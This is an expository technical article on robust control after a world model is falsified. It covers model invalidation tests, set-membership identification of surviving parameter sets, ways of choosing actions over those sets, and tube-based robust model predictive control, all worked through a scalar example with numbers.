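# Acting robustly over the models that survive when a world model is falsified

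## From one falsified model to a set of surviving models

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into inputs to that system, and most controllers that plan ahead rely on a model of how the system responds. When the measurements contradict the model, the controller must still choose an input at the next time step. One way to do this is to collect every model that the measurements have not ruled out and choose inputs whose results are acceptable under all of them. This approach combines model falsification, which tests whether a given model could have produced the data, with robust control, the design of one controller for a whole family of models. Researchers have tried it on problems including drug infusion during anaesthesia and swinging up a pole on a moving cart.

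A world model is a description, usually mathematical, from which one can predict what would happen if the controller took a given action. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for both hand-written equations and simulators learned by a neural network. They warn that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, so its relevant parts should be open to monitoring while the system runs. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety relative to the model supports only a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of safety over n steps. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. Ammann accordingly includes run-time monitoring in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of a British government research effort, and describes it as checking whether incoming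 observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment.

### A model that the data contradict

The simplest system in which all of this can happen has one state and one unknown number:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the state, for example the deviation of a temperature from its target, and u is the controller's input. The number a is constant. If nobody intervenes, the deviation dies away when a is strictly between −1 and 1 and grows when a is larger than 1. The disturbance w is whatever the model leaves unexplained, and at each step it may take any value between −1 and 1, including the most harmful one. That limit of 1 is the disturbance bound, and a model counts as falsified once it leaves a larger deviation unexplained in a single step. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies this system when both the sign and size of a are unknown.

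Suppose the old model has a = 0.5. The controller then applies u = −0.5x, which cancels the predicted movement and leaves only the disturbance. At x = 4 it applies u = −2, and the old model predicts a next state of 0.5 × 4 − 2 + w, which lies between −1 and 1. The sensor reads 5. Under the old model, reaching 5 would require a disturbance of 5, but the bound is 1, so the observation falsifies the model. Control engineers also call this invalidation.

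*Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) gives a general definition, under which data leave a model unfalsified exactly when some parameter value in the permitted range, together with some sequence of permitted disturbances, reproduces every measurement with zero prediction error. Ordinary system identification looks for the parameters that fit best and often tolerates the remaining error, whereas the falsification test checks only whether an exact fit exists. This makes the test a feasibility problem, which a computer can often solve. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) formulates it as a mixed-integer linear program for systems that switch between several simple modes of behaviour. If the program has no solution, the model could not have produced the data with any combination of state,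 input and noise values. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses the same kind of test to detect faults.

The test came into robust control at the end of the 1980s. Robust design methods assumed both noise added to the signals and bounded errors in the dynamics, while the popular identification methods attributed all error to noise. An engineer could therefore design a controller for an uncertain model but had no systematic way to check the uncertainty description against an experiment. In *Model Invalidation*, Smith and Doyle (1989) asked whether the uncertain model could have produced the observed inputs and outputs. Three years later, in *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) worked out a computable condition for a large class of models. They noted that the word "validation" was misleading, since an experiment can only invalidate a model. Later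 writers, including Hühnerbein and colleagues, trace the idea to Karl Popper's philosophy of science.

If the sensor and the bound are right, a failed test rules out one model, but it does not identify a replacement. In the example, the step from 4 to 5 fits a = 1.5 with a disturbance of 1, a = 1.75 with no disturbance, and a = 2 with a disturbance of −1. Solving the equation for a with w at its two limits shows that every value in between fits too, so the data so far leave the whole interval from 1.5 to 2 as the surviving set.

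The observation refutes only the combination of a = 0.5 and disturbances of at most 1, so a may not be the mistake. Somebody with good reason to believe a = 0.5 could keep it by raising the bound to 5. Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer sees only inputs and outputs, and can attribute the whole discrepancy to either noise or the dynamics. In practice, engineers run many experiments to try to separate the two. Hühnerbein and colleagues compute the smallest disturbances that would make a model consistent with the data, and prove that more data can never lower that minimum. The drawback of raising the bound to 5 is that the controller must then plan for a disturbance of 5 in either direction at every step.

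The old model may also have been right until a part broke. Smith and Doyle proposed using the test to detect such changes while a controller is operating. A slow rise in the disturbances needed to explain the data suggests wear, while a sudden jump suggests a failure. Measurements from before the failure then describe a system that no longer exists, so using them to exclude models would be an error. Under this explanation, a in the running example is constant from x = 4 onwards, the bound stays at 1, and only data from that step onwards count.

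### Two responses

The old controller does not stabilize the system for any surviving value of a. Under a rule of the form u = −kx, the state follows x(t+1) = (a − k)x(t) + w(t), which, as Ho notes, is stable only if a and k differ by less than 1. The old rule has k = 0.5, so a − k lies between 1 and 1.5 for the surviving values. At a = 2, the state grows from 5 to 7.5 to 11.25 even without a disturbance. At a = 1.5, a − k is exactly 1, so a constant disturbance of 1 adds 1 to the state at every step.

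Switching the controller off does worse. With u = 0, the state is multiplied by a at each step, so at a = 2 an undisturbed state doubles each time, from 5 to 10 to 20. Setting u = 0 looks like the obvious safe fallback, and it was one under the old model, where a = 0.5 would have halved any deviation at each step.

One response to a falsified model is a baseline controller, a fixed backup policy that designers prepare in advance and that takes over when they no longer trust the main model. It needs little computation when it takes over and no explanation of what went wrong. It does need a reliable trigger, a known set of states from which it still works, and a timely handover. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists checks of this kind for robots and vehicles, including whether the observations are fresh, the model applies to the current situation, and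 the backup is feasible. The monitor, main planner and recovery mechanism may also depend on the same sensors, clocks or internal state estimates, so one fault could disable all three. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state their independence assumptions explicitly and test handovers that fail.

A baseline also depends on a model. Somebody judged it safe based on a belief about the system, and the data may have just refuted that belief. The baseline u = 0 in the example has this problem.

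The alternative is to act over the surviving set, which also requires preparation, but of a different kind. The version in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) requires the designer to supply a model class that contains the true system. The model class is the set of all candidate models before any data exclude some of them. The parameters and the disturbance must both lie in bounded ranges. The designer also needs a robust design routine, which takes a candidate model and returns a policy that still works if the candidate is slightly off.

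Ho and colleagues argue that these demands are modest. Physics often gives the form of the equations even when nobody knows the numbers in them, and the class may be arbitrarily large, with only an unknown few of its members describing the true system exactly. They defend the need for a design routine by arguing that if robust control cannot solve the problem for a nearly known system, there is no hope of solving it for an unknown one. The argument about the design routine seems hard to dispute. The argument about physics is persuasive for a mechanical arm with unknown masses, but much less so for a system that includes people. Requiring the class to contain the true system is also a strong demand. If the example had allowed only values of a between −1 and 1, the single observation of 5 would have excluded every candidate and left nothing to act on. When the set of surviving models is empty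 or too large to use, a fixed baseline can be the better choice.

### The loop

Acting over the surviving models is a cycle that begins when the data falsify the current model and set off an alarm. The controller moves to a wider model class, discards the members that the data exclude, and picks an action that is acceptable under the rest. The system's response provides new data, which may exclude more models, and the controller chooses again over the models that remain.

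In one cycle of the example, the state is 5 and the surviving values of a run from 1.5 to 2. Suppose the controller plays u = −8.75, which would cancel the movement exactly if a were 1.75, the middle of the interval. The next state then lies between −2.25 and 2.25, whatever the true a and the disturbance are. If it is 2, only values of a between 1.95 and 2 remain, and the controller could choose its next input far more precisely. A next state of 0 would rule out less, leaving values from 1.55 to 1.95. The term a x also vanishes at x = 0, so the following measurement would give no information about a. A controller that keeps the state close to its target therefore learns about a slowly.

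If a stays constant and the bound is correct, the set never grows and never loses the true value, but it may not shrink.

Implementations differ in how they use the set. When the candidates form a finite list, the algorithm in *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference* (2023) tests each against the incoming data and returns all that remain. The algorithm of Ho and colleagues selects a single consistent parameter at each step, uses the design routine to get a policy for it, applies the resulting input and records the outcome. Their selection rule changes parameters only when the data require it. Other designs require the action to be safe under every surviving model.

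Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues took this stricter course in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018). Propofol, a common anaesthetic, lowers blood pressure, and patients differ widely in how strongly they react. The team had ten models of the reaction, each from a different at-risk patient, and built a safety system that keeps blood pressure within bounds under all ten. Such a system is cautious, because the most sensitive patient in the set limits the dose for everybody. To make it less cautious, the team had the system discard a model when its prediction differs from the measured blood pressure by more than 17 per cent, then recalculate what is safe under the models that remain.

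On clinical data, the first few minutes of measurement were enough to exclude outlying models, although blood pressure alone could not have identified the patient's true model. The method is useful for safety because the controller stays as cautious as before when the data are too poor to exclude any model. The guarantee is limited because Yousefi and colleagues took the 17 per cent from the largest prediction error among the same ten patients, and they concede that the set may not contain a new patient's model.

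### Three ways to choose over a set

Several actions may be acceptable under all the surviving models, or none may be, and in either case the controller needs a rule for choosing. In an invented example with two surviving models, A and B, a cautious policy loses 10 if A is true and 9 if B is true, while a bold policy loses 12 if A is true and 1 if B is true.

Maximin chooses the policy with the best result under its least favourable model. The cautious policy loses at most 10 and the bold one up to 12, so maximin selects the cautious one. (When the results are losses, the same rule is called minimax.) Ho applies it to the running system by looking for the controller that minimises the largest possible |x| over every a in the class and every permitted disturbance. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, a single far-fetched surviving model can determine the choice.

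Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from what the controller could have achieved had it known the true model. If these two policies are the only ones available, the cautious policy has a regret of 0 under A and 8 under B, and the bold policy has a regret of 2 under A and 0 under B, so the rule selects the bold policy. Minimax regret agrees with maximin whenever the best attainable result is the same under every surviving model. This is true for a single step of the running example, where a controller that knew the value of a could always bring the next state to within 1 of zero.

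Bayesian averaging gives each surviving model a probability and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability of A, the cautious policy loses 9 + p on average and the bold policy loses 1 + 11p, so the bold policy is better when p is below 0.8. The falsification test only sorts models into possible and impossible, so p has to come from another source. Dalrymple and colleagues allow either a set of models or a distribution over them, because they want guarantees that can handle uncertainty with or without known probabilities.

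## Computing the set of models that still fit the data

Each of these rules needs the surviving set, so the controller has to compute it first. The usual method is set-membership identification, which keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data with disturbances inside the bound. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 1971. It gives flight control and building heating as typical applications, because wind gusts and heat exchange with the outside are erratic but bounded.

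### The update

A transition consists of a state, the controller's input in that state, and the state that follows. In the running example, rearranging the system equation gives the disturbance behind a transition:

w(t) = x(t+1) − a x(t) − u(t)

Everything on the right except a is a measurement or a known input, so each candidate value of a implies one disturbance. The candidate survives the transition if that disturbance lies between −1 and 1. The surviving set consists of the values of a that survive every transition.

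Suppose the model class contains every a from −3 to 3. The transition from 4 to 5 under u = −2 implies a disturbance of 7 − 4a, which leaves the interval from 1.5 to 2, as before. The controller then applies u = −8.75, and the next state is −0.25. The implied disturbance is now 8.5 − 5a, which rules out values above 1.9 and leaves the interval from 1.5 to 1.9.

A transition from state x allows a window of values of a that is 2/|x| wide, which is 0.5 at x = 4 and 0.4 at x = 5. At x = −0.25 the window is 8 wide, wider than the whole model class. Because its position varies, it can still cut off part of the surviving interval, but it rarely does. If the controller applies u = 0.425, which cancels the movement for a = 1.7, the transition excludes values only if the new state is more than 0.95 away from zero. If the true value is 1.7 and the disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere between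 −1 and 1, there is a 5 per cent chance of this.

### Several unknown parameters

Most systems have several states and inputs, and the scalar a becomes a pair of matrices:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Write θ for A and B side by side, z(t) for the state and input stacked into one vector, and W for the set of allowed disturbances. After T transitions the surviving set is

Θ_T = { θ : x(t+1) − θ z(t) lies in W for every t from 0 to T − 1 }

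When W is a box, each transition confines each row of θ to the region between two parallel planes, which *Zonotope-based Set-membership Parameter Identification of Linear Systems with Additive and Multiplicative Uncertainties* (2017) calls a strip. A strip is unbounded in every direction parallel to its planes.

The running example shows this when the strength b of the input is also unknown, so that x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t). The transition from 4 to 5 only requires 4a − 2b to lie between 4 and 6, and the transition from 5 to −0.25 requires 5a − 8.75b to lie between −1.25 and 0.75. Each condition confines (a, b) to a strip. The two strips intersect in a parallelogram, where a ranges from 1.34 to 2.2 and b from 0.68 to 1.4.

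They cross only because the controller used a different ratio of input to state each time. If it had applied u = −2x at every step, every transition would have constrained the same combination, a − 2b, and no amount of data would have separated a from b. *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (Bisoffi, De Persis and Tesi, 2020) proves the general condition. If the disturbance has limits in every direction, the surviving set is bounded exactly when the matrix with columns z(t) has full row rank. This means that the recorded states and inputs vary in every direction, which an engineer can check from the data.

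The same update works for some nonlinear systems, because the model only has to be linear in its parameters. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) uses it for systems in which states and inputs multiply each other.

Sensor error is harder to handle because the unknown a multiplies an unknown error. If each reading in the example could be off by 0.5, the transition from 4 to 5 would allow values of a from about 1.22 to 2.43 instead of 1.5 to 2. With several parameters and a longer record, the surviving set may not be convex. *A unified framework for solving a general class of conditional and robust set-membership estimation problems* (2014) handles such problems by describing a larger set that includes the unknown errors as well as the parameters, then projecting it onto the parameters.

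### Storing the set

For linear models with a box-shaped disturbance bound, the exact surviving set is a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each transition can add two faces for each component of the state, and a controller that plans against the set has to account for all of them. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) notes that the exact set can become arbitrarily complex. Engineers therefore often enclose it in a simpler shape, which contains every surviving model but also includes some that the data have excluded.

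Readmitting falsified models can make a solvable problem look impossible. In the example with unknown a and b, the smallest box around the parallelogram has almost four times its area. The rule u = −1.75x stabilizes every model in the parallelogram, since a − 1.75b lies between −0.25 and 0.15 there. No rule of the form u = −kx stabilizes every model in the box, because stabilizing the corner at a = 2.2 and b = 0.68 requires k above 1.76, while stabilizing the corner at a = 1.34 and b = 1.4 requires k below 1.68.

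The table compares common shapes, with standard definitions such as those in *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025).

| Shape | Definition | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | All θ with Hθ ≤ h | Exact for the linear case above | Faces accumulate with the data |
| Ellipsoid | (θ − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1 | Loose at corners; adds at least 57 per cent to the area of the parallelogram | Fixed size |
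| Zonotope | c + Gξ, with each entry of ξ between −1 and 1 | Exact for the parallelogram, loose for lopsided sets because it is always symmetric | Compact, but hard to convert into faces |
| Constrained zonotope | A zonotope whose ξ must also satisfy linear equations | Can represent any polytope exactly | Description grows with each exact update |
| Polytope with fixed face directions | Hθ ≤ h, where only h changes | Depends on the directions chosen | Fixed number of faces, a few linear programs per update |

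Some set descriptions can require much more computation than others. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) compares zonotopes and ellipsoids as descriptions of safe states. An ellipsoid adds one convex constraint to the controller's planning problem. Converting a zonotope with m columns in G and n dimensions into faces can add as many as twice the binomial coefficient "m choose n" constraints, which is 31,008 for m = 20 and n = 5. But the zonotopes in that comparison covered more of the safe states. For constrained zonotopes, *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) avoids similarly rapid growth by computing a looser polytope whose number of faces grows only linearly.

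Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, according to work cited in *Ellipsotopes* (2021), so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. For linear models, the basic questions about the exact set are still easy to answer. Testing whether a candidate model survives takes one pass through the data, and finding a parameter's lowest and highest values among the surviving models takes two linear programs.

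Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive receding horizon control for constrained MIMO systems*, limit the number of faces of the polytope. Their algorithm keeps the exact set until it reaches a chosen number of faces. After that, it rotates each new face to the nearest direction in a fixed list and solves a linear program to place the face as close in as possible without cutting off any surviving model. Each new set still lies inside the previous one, which their safety proof requires.

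*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) also limits the number of faces, and it processes the last several transitions together. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost* (2019) states that processing transitions in blocks improves the identification. For example, if the class allows a from −3 to 3 and b from 0.5 to 1.5, a controller that draws a new box after each of the two transitions ends with a from 1.25 to 2.25 and b from 0.63 to 1.43. A controller that waits for both transitions and draws one box gets tighter limits, because it fits the box to the parallelogram where the strips cross.

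### How fast the set shrinks

A correct bound on the disturbance is enough to keep the true parameters in the set, but how far the set shrinks also depends on the disturbances that occur and the states visited. If the true value is a* and the disturbance at a positive state x was w*, the window runs from a* − (1 − w*)/x to a* + (1 + w*)/x. The lower end comes close to a* only if w* was close to 1, and the upper end only if it was close to −1. If the disturbance were zero every time, the set would never become narrower than 2 divided by the largest |x| visited.

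Proofs of convergence therefore usually assume random disturbances that keep coming close to their limits. Among T independent, uniform draws between −1 and 1, the largest falls short of 1 by 2/(T + 1) on average. This gap and the width of the set both shrink in proportion to 1/T, faster than the 1/√T rate for the error of an ordinary least-squares estimate.

Li and colleagues proved the first such rate for linear dynamical systems. They assume independent, identically distributed disturbances with mean zero, inside a cube whose limits are tight in every coordinate. States and inputs must stay bounded and keep varying in all directions, which a designer can arrange by adding random noise to the inputs of a suitable robust controller. With high probability, the largest distance between two surviving θ is then at most of the order of

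n_x^1.5 (n_x + n_u)² / T

apart from logarithmic factors, where n_x and n_u are the numbers of states and inputs. The dependence on dimension is worse than for least squares. They suspect that their proof is responsible, since simulations did not show it.

In simulations of a linearized Boeing 747, the surviving sets were smaller than 90 per cent confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster. The comparison gives set membership an advantage, because the confidence regions do not use the disturbance bound and are computed with conservative constants. If the disturbances are Gaussian, and therefore unbounded, set membership does not converge.

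The convergence rate also depends on the shape of the disturbance set. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the 1/T rate to any polytope for some disturbance distributions, including the uniform and truncated Gaussian. For a uniform distribution on a round ball in n dimensions, the paper's bound shrinks as T to the power −2/(n + 1). This equals the least-squares rate at n = 3 and is slower in higher dimensions, because a ball has no flat faces and few disturbances land near any given part of its surface. In the paper's Boeing 747 simulation, however, the ball did only slightly worse than a polytope, so the bound may be pessimistic.

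Convergence results for simplified sets are weaker. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* proves that polytopes of fixed complexity also converge to the true parameters with probability 1, but Li and colleagues say the convergence rates of such approximations are unknown. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the convergence rate for the exact set to a class of nonlinear systems, still assuming independent, identically distributed disturbances.

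### What to reopen and what to discard

All of these results assume that the model class is right and the parameters are constant, and an invalidation casts doubt on both.

Starting with a wider range for a parameter adds little uncertainty once an informative transition arrives. In the original example, where only a was unknown, an initial range of −30 to 30 would have left the same interval from 1.5 to 2 after the step from 4 to 5. For systems that are stable without control, Tanaskovic and colleagues can start from loose limits on how strongly the output responds to a brief input and how quickly the response dies away. Adding unknown parameters leaves more uncertainty. When b was unknown too, the same two transitions left a between 1.34 and 2.2 instead of between 1.5 and 1.9.

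A model class can also be defined without knowing the form of the system's equation. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, assume only that the system's response is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in state. They compute the highest and lowest functions consistent with noisy samples, and reject the model if no function between them could have produced a new trajectory.

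In the running example, this would replace a x with an unknown function f(x) whose slope stays between -3 and 3. The step from 4 to 5 puts f(4) between 6 and 8, so f(5) can lie anywhere from 3 to 11. Under the linear class, the same observation put that value between 7.5 and 10. The wider class protects against a wrong equation, but it needs far more data to reach the same precision, as well as a trustworthy limit on the slope. Jin and colleagues can estimate this limit from samples, but their guarantee then holds only with high probability.

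An engineer could reopen the class in stages, starting with the parameters that a known fault might have changed and adding others only if the set becomes empty. This keeps the early sets small, but until the set becomes empty, the controller may be acting on a set that does not contain the true system.

Old data raise a similar problem. Suppose that a was 0.5 before the failure, and that a transition from 6 to 0.4 under u = −3 allowed values from 0.4 to 0.73. Keeping both that transition and the step from 4 to 5 would leave no surviving models, so the conflict would at least be visible. A smaller change can be more dangerous because some models may still fit both the old and new data. For example, if a rises from 1.5 to 1.9, transitions at x = 5 might allow 1.2 to 1.6 before the change and 1.55 to 1.95 after it. Using both leaves 1.55 to 1.6, which looks like a precise estimate but excludes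 the new true value.

Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019), in *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying systems*, applied a method that assumes constant parameters to a simulated mass on a spring with slowly falling damping. At step 42, when the damping was only 3 per cent below its initial value, the output left the predicted range. The surviving set became empty at the next step and the control algorithm failed, although the original class covered every value that the damping ever took. Slower change would only have postponed the failure. They suggest that an empty set could serve as a fault alarm, but such an alarm can come late, as the narrow interval above shows.

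If the time of a sudden failure is known, the controller can discard all earlier data. Otherwise, it can add transitions from newest to oldest and stop before one that would leave no models in the set. The transitions it keeps may still include some from before the failure. When in doubt, it is safer to discard a transition, because keeping an invalid one can remove the true model, while discarding a valid one can only enlarge the set.

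### Parameters that drift

When a system wears gradually, there is no single moment after which all data are valid. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski keep old measurements but let each one constrain the parameters less as it ages, based on an assumed limit on how fast the parameters can change.

Suppose the parameter *a* in the running example can change by at most 0.02 per step. If a transition shows that *a* is between 1.5 and 1.9, the interval widens to 1.48 to 1.92 one step later and to 1.3 to 2.1 after ten steps. New measurements narrow the interval, but a controller that holds the state near zero gets few useful ones. Without useful measurements, the upper end would reach the class limit of 3 after 55 steps, and the lower end would reach −3 after 225.

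With several parameters, a linear program finds how much one step of drift could change the output predicted from each old measurement. The algorithm widens the corresponding strip by that amount at every step. It keeps only a chosen number of the most recent measurements, to keep the description of the set small. The set provably always contains the current true parameters if the limits on the disturbance, the sensor error, the parameter range and the rate of change are all correct. Limits that are too loose preserve this guarantee but make the controller more cautious.

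In the spring simulation, the new method kept the output within its constraints for all 1,000 steps while the damping varied between 0.3 and 1. The evidence is limited to simulations. The control guarantee covers only systems that are stable without control, which excludes the running example when a is above 1, but the rule for widening the set doesn't depend on stability.

A limit on drift helps little with a sudden break. To allow a jump from 0.5 to 1.7 in one step, the limit would have to be 1.2 per step, and each old interval would widen by 2.4 at every step. Old data would immediately become almost useless, so discarding them is simpler.

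### Trading disturbance size against parameter uncertainty

The calculations so far fixed the disturbance bound at 1. With a unknown and b = 1, a candidate value of a survives both transitions if neither |7 − 4a| nor |8.5 − 5a| exceeds the bound, so each bound leaves a different set. The last column below gives the largest distance from zero that the next state could reach from x = 5 if the controller cancels the movement predicted by the midpoint of the interval.

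| Assumed bound | Surviving values of a | Largest next deviation from x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | about 1.72 only | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.625 to 1.8 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 4 |

Raising the bound hurts twice, because the controller must allow for larger disturbances and the data exclude fewer values of a.

The smallest bound in the table is what Hühnerbein and colleagues call the optimistic solution, the minimum they compute with the parameters free to vary. For their pessimistic solution, they look for a disturbance set large enough to cover every disturbance sequence that the measurements allow under the chosen parameters. The sensors here are exact, so each value of a implies a single sequence and the two solutions coincide.

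Sensor error makes the optimistic and pessimistic bounds diverge. If each reading in the example could be off by 0.1, errors alone could explain all the readings, so the optimistic bound would be zero. The pessimistic bound would be about 0.38, because the errors might have concealed larger disturbances. Computing the pessimistic bound in general means solving a problem with infinitely many constraints, which Hühnerbein and colleagues do by searching for a finite number of worst cases. A solution exists only if the measurements put some limit on the possible disturbances.

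Both calculations were tested on a simulated pendulum on a cart, using a linear model, so the "disturbance" was the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear. As data accumulated, the pessimistic value rose at times and fell at others, but it always stayed above the optimistic one.

The exchange also helps in judging the old model. Keeping a = 0.5 required a bound of 5 after the step from 4 to 5, and the next transition raises this to 6. If the true value is 1.7, the old model leaves an error of 1.2x + w, which grows with the state, so no constant bound can cover it for all states. Unexplained deviations that grow in proportion to the state therefore suggest a wrong parameter more than an underestimated disturbance.

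Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic value bounds future disturbances. The figure of 0.11 comes from two transitions, and the third disturbance may well be larger. *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020) estimates an unknown noise bound from data before forming the set. *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning for linear discrete-time systems with robust stability guarantees* (2022) multiplies its estimate by a factor greater than 1 because the data are finite, then enlarges the parameter set until it contains the true parameters with a prescribed probability.

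Li and colleagues add a margin, which shrinks in proportion to 1/T for common distributions, to the smallest bound that fits the data. The surviving set still converges, but it contains the true system only with high probability, and only if the disturbances meet the paper's statistical assumptions. The set would be certain to contain the true system if the bound were known in advance to be correct.

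## Keeping every surviving model within the constraints

Most systems have limits, such as how far a valve can open or how hot a reactor may get. Once the controller has a surviving set, it can look for inputs that respect these limits under every model in the set and every allowed disturbance. In the running example, suppose the state must stay between −6 and 6 and the input between −10 and 10. The state is 5, and the surviving values of the parameter a run from 1.5 to 2.

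The rule u = −1.75x is enough from this state. It gives x(t+1) = (a − 1.75)x(t) + w(t), and a − 1.75 lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.25 |x(t)| + 1

Starting from 5, the state is within 2.25 of zero after one step, 1.56 after two and 1.39 after three, and the bound approaches 4/3. The first input, −8.75, is the largest in magnitude. But from x = 6, the same rule would give an input of −10.5, which is outside the limit. The controller then has to find another input and check that it will not lead to a constraint violation later.

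Robust model predictive control (MPC) does this by planning a few steps ahead and planning again after every measurement:

1. For a candidate plan, predict all the states that the surviving models and allowed disturbances could produce over the next N steps.
2. Tighten the limits on the planned path, so that all of these states and the matching inputs stay within the real limits.
3. Choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those that pass.
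4. Apply its first input and measure the new state.
5. Remove the models that the new transition excludes, and return to the first step.

### Planning with feedback

The simplest plan is a fixed list of inputs. Abdelsalam, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Adaptive Tube-Enhanced Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trace the first robust MPC methods that planned this way to 1987. They say these methods are too cautious because the plan ignores feedback, even though the controller will see the new state before it chooses the next input.

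In the example, a fixed list of inputs fails even if a is known to be 2. After one step, the disturbance alone spreads the possible states over an interval of width 2. Each further step doubles the width and adds 2, giving 6 after two steps and 14 after three. The permitted range from −6 to 6 is 12 wide, so no fixed list of three inputs can guarantee the state stays inside it. The rule u = −1.75x easily keeps the state inside the range, even when a is unknown, because it reacts to each deviation before the system can amplify it.

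In principle, the controller could search for the best reaction to every possible future state. Abdelsalam and colleagues describe that problem as very difficult to solve for nonlinear systems, if a solution can be found at all. Tube MPC is a compromise. The designer fixes the form of the reaction in advance, usually as

u = Kx + v

where K is a constant feedback gain (−1.75 in the example) and v is a correction that the planner chooses for each step. The tube is the sequence of sets X₀, X₁, …, X_N that contain the state at each step of the plan. Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, in *Robust MPC with recursive model update* (2019), require the following of it:

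- X₀ contains the measured state.
- X_{l+1} contains A(θ)x + B(θ)(Kx + v_l) + w for every x in X_l, every surviving θ and every allowed w.
- Every x in X_l, together with its input Kx + v_l, satisfies the limits.
- X_N lies in a terminal set, from which a known rule can continue indefinitely.

In the example, each X_l is an interval with centre z_l and half-width α_l, and the second condition becomes

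z_{l+1} = v_l

α_{l+1} = 0.25(|z_l| + α_l) + 1

The centres z_l form the nominal path, and the half-widths α_l bound how far the real state can be from it. To keep the whole interval within the limits, the planner needs |z_l| + α_l ≤ 6 for the state and |v_l − 1.75z_l| + 1.75α_l ≤ 10 for the input. This is called constraint tightening, because it keeps the nominal path at least α_l from the state limit and reserves 1.75α_l of the input range for feedback. At x = 6, the planner can choose v = 0.5, which brings the input to exactly −10, its limit, and puts the next state between −2 and 3.

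Tightening the constraints reduces performance little when the target is zero, far from the limits. It reduces performance more when the best operating point lies near a limit, as it often does in industrial processes. Suppose the aim is to hold the state as high as possible. With a between 1.5 and 2, the highest centre that the rule u = −1.75x + v can hold is 3.5, because the tube around it extends from 1 to 6. If a were known, the centre could be 5, which is 1 below the limit to leave room for the disturbance. Uncertainty about a therefore lowers the centre by 1.5. When the next transition narrows the surviving interval to 1.5 to 1.9, as in the previous section, and the gain changes to −1.7, the highest centre rises to 3.8, which recovers a fifth of that loss.

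With several states, the planner must check the worst surviving θ at every corner of every X_l. Lorenzen and colleagues make this manageable with a homothetic tube, in which all the sets have the same shape and the planner may move and scale each one. For a given corner, finding the worst θ in a polytope is a linear program, which the planner can use duality to replace with linear inequalities in extra variables. The planning problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that solvers handle quickly. A new surviving set changes only the numbers in the program's constraints.

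### Why a valid plan leads to another

A plan that satisfies the limits for N steps could still leave the system in a state from which a violation is inevitable. The terminal set prevents this. In the example, the interval |x| ≤ r is suitable if the rule u = −1.75x keeps the state inside it and satisfies the input limit throughout it. The first condition requires 0.25r + 1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 4/3. The second requires 1.75r ≤ 10, so r can be at most about 5.7. The largest such terminal set, |x| ≤ 5.7, contains the interval from −2 to 3 that the plan from x = 6 reaches after one step.

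Recursive feasibility means that a planner with a valid plan now will have one at every later step. The standard proof constructs the next plan from the current one. The controller applies the first input, and the new state lies in X₁ because the true model is in the surviving set and the disturbance stays within its bound. The rest of the old plan is still valid from there, but it is one step short. The planner appends a step with v = 0, which keeps the state in the terminal set by that set's definition. This gives a valid plan of full length, which the planner can use if it doesn't find a better one.

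The construction uses the old surviving set, but the new plan must satisfy the constraints for every model in the new set. If the new set lies inside the old one, each constraint covers fewer models than before, so a plan that satisfied all the constraints still does. This is why the updating algorithms in the previous section keep each simplified set inside its predecessor. An updated set that included models outside the old set could invalidate the plan, even if it contained the true model.

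### When the set grows

A falsified model breaks both steps of the proof. In the original example, the sensor read 5 when the old model allowed at most 1. The state was no longer in X₁, so the rest of the old plan no longer applied. The new surviving interval, from 1.5 to 2, was also not contained in the old set, which was just 0.5. The guarantee had also failed before the alarm. If the state limit had been 4.5, the state would already have violated it when the measurement revealed that the model was wrong.

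Replanning may be impossible after the set grows. Suppose that the state x is 5 and a new alarm forces the controller to consider values of a from 1.5 to 3. Even with the strongest permitted input, −10, the next state could be 3 × 5 − 10 + 1 = 6, and the one after that could be 3 × 6 − 10 + 1 = 9. No controller can rule out a violation from this state. A controller could rule one out from x = 4, because the same calculation gives 3 and then 0.

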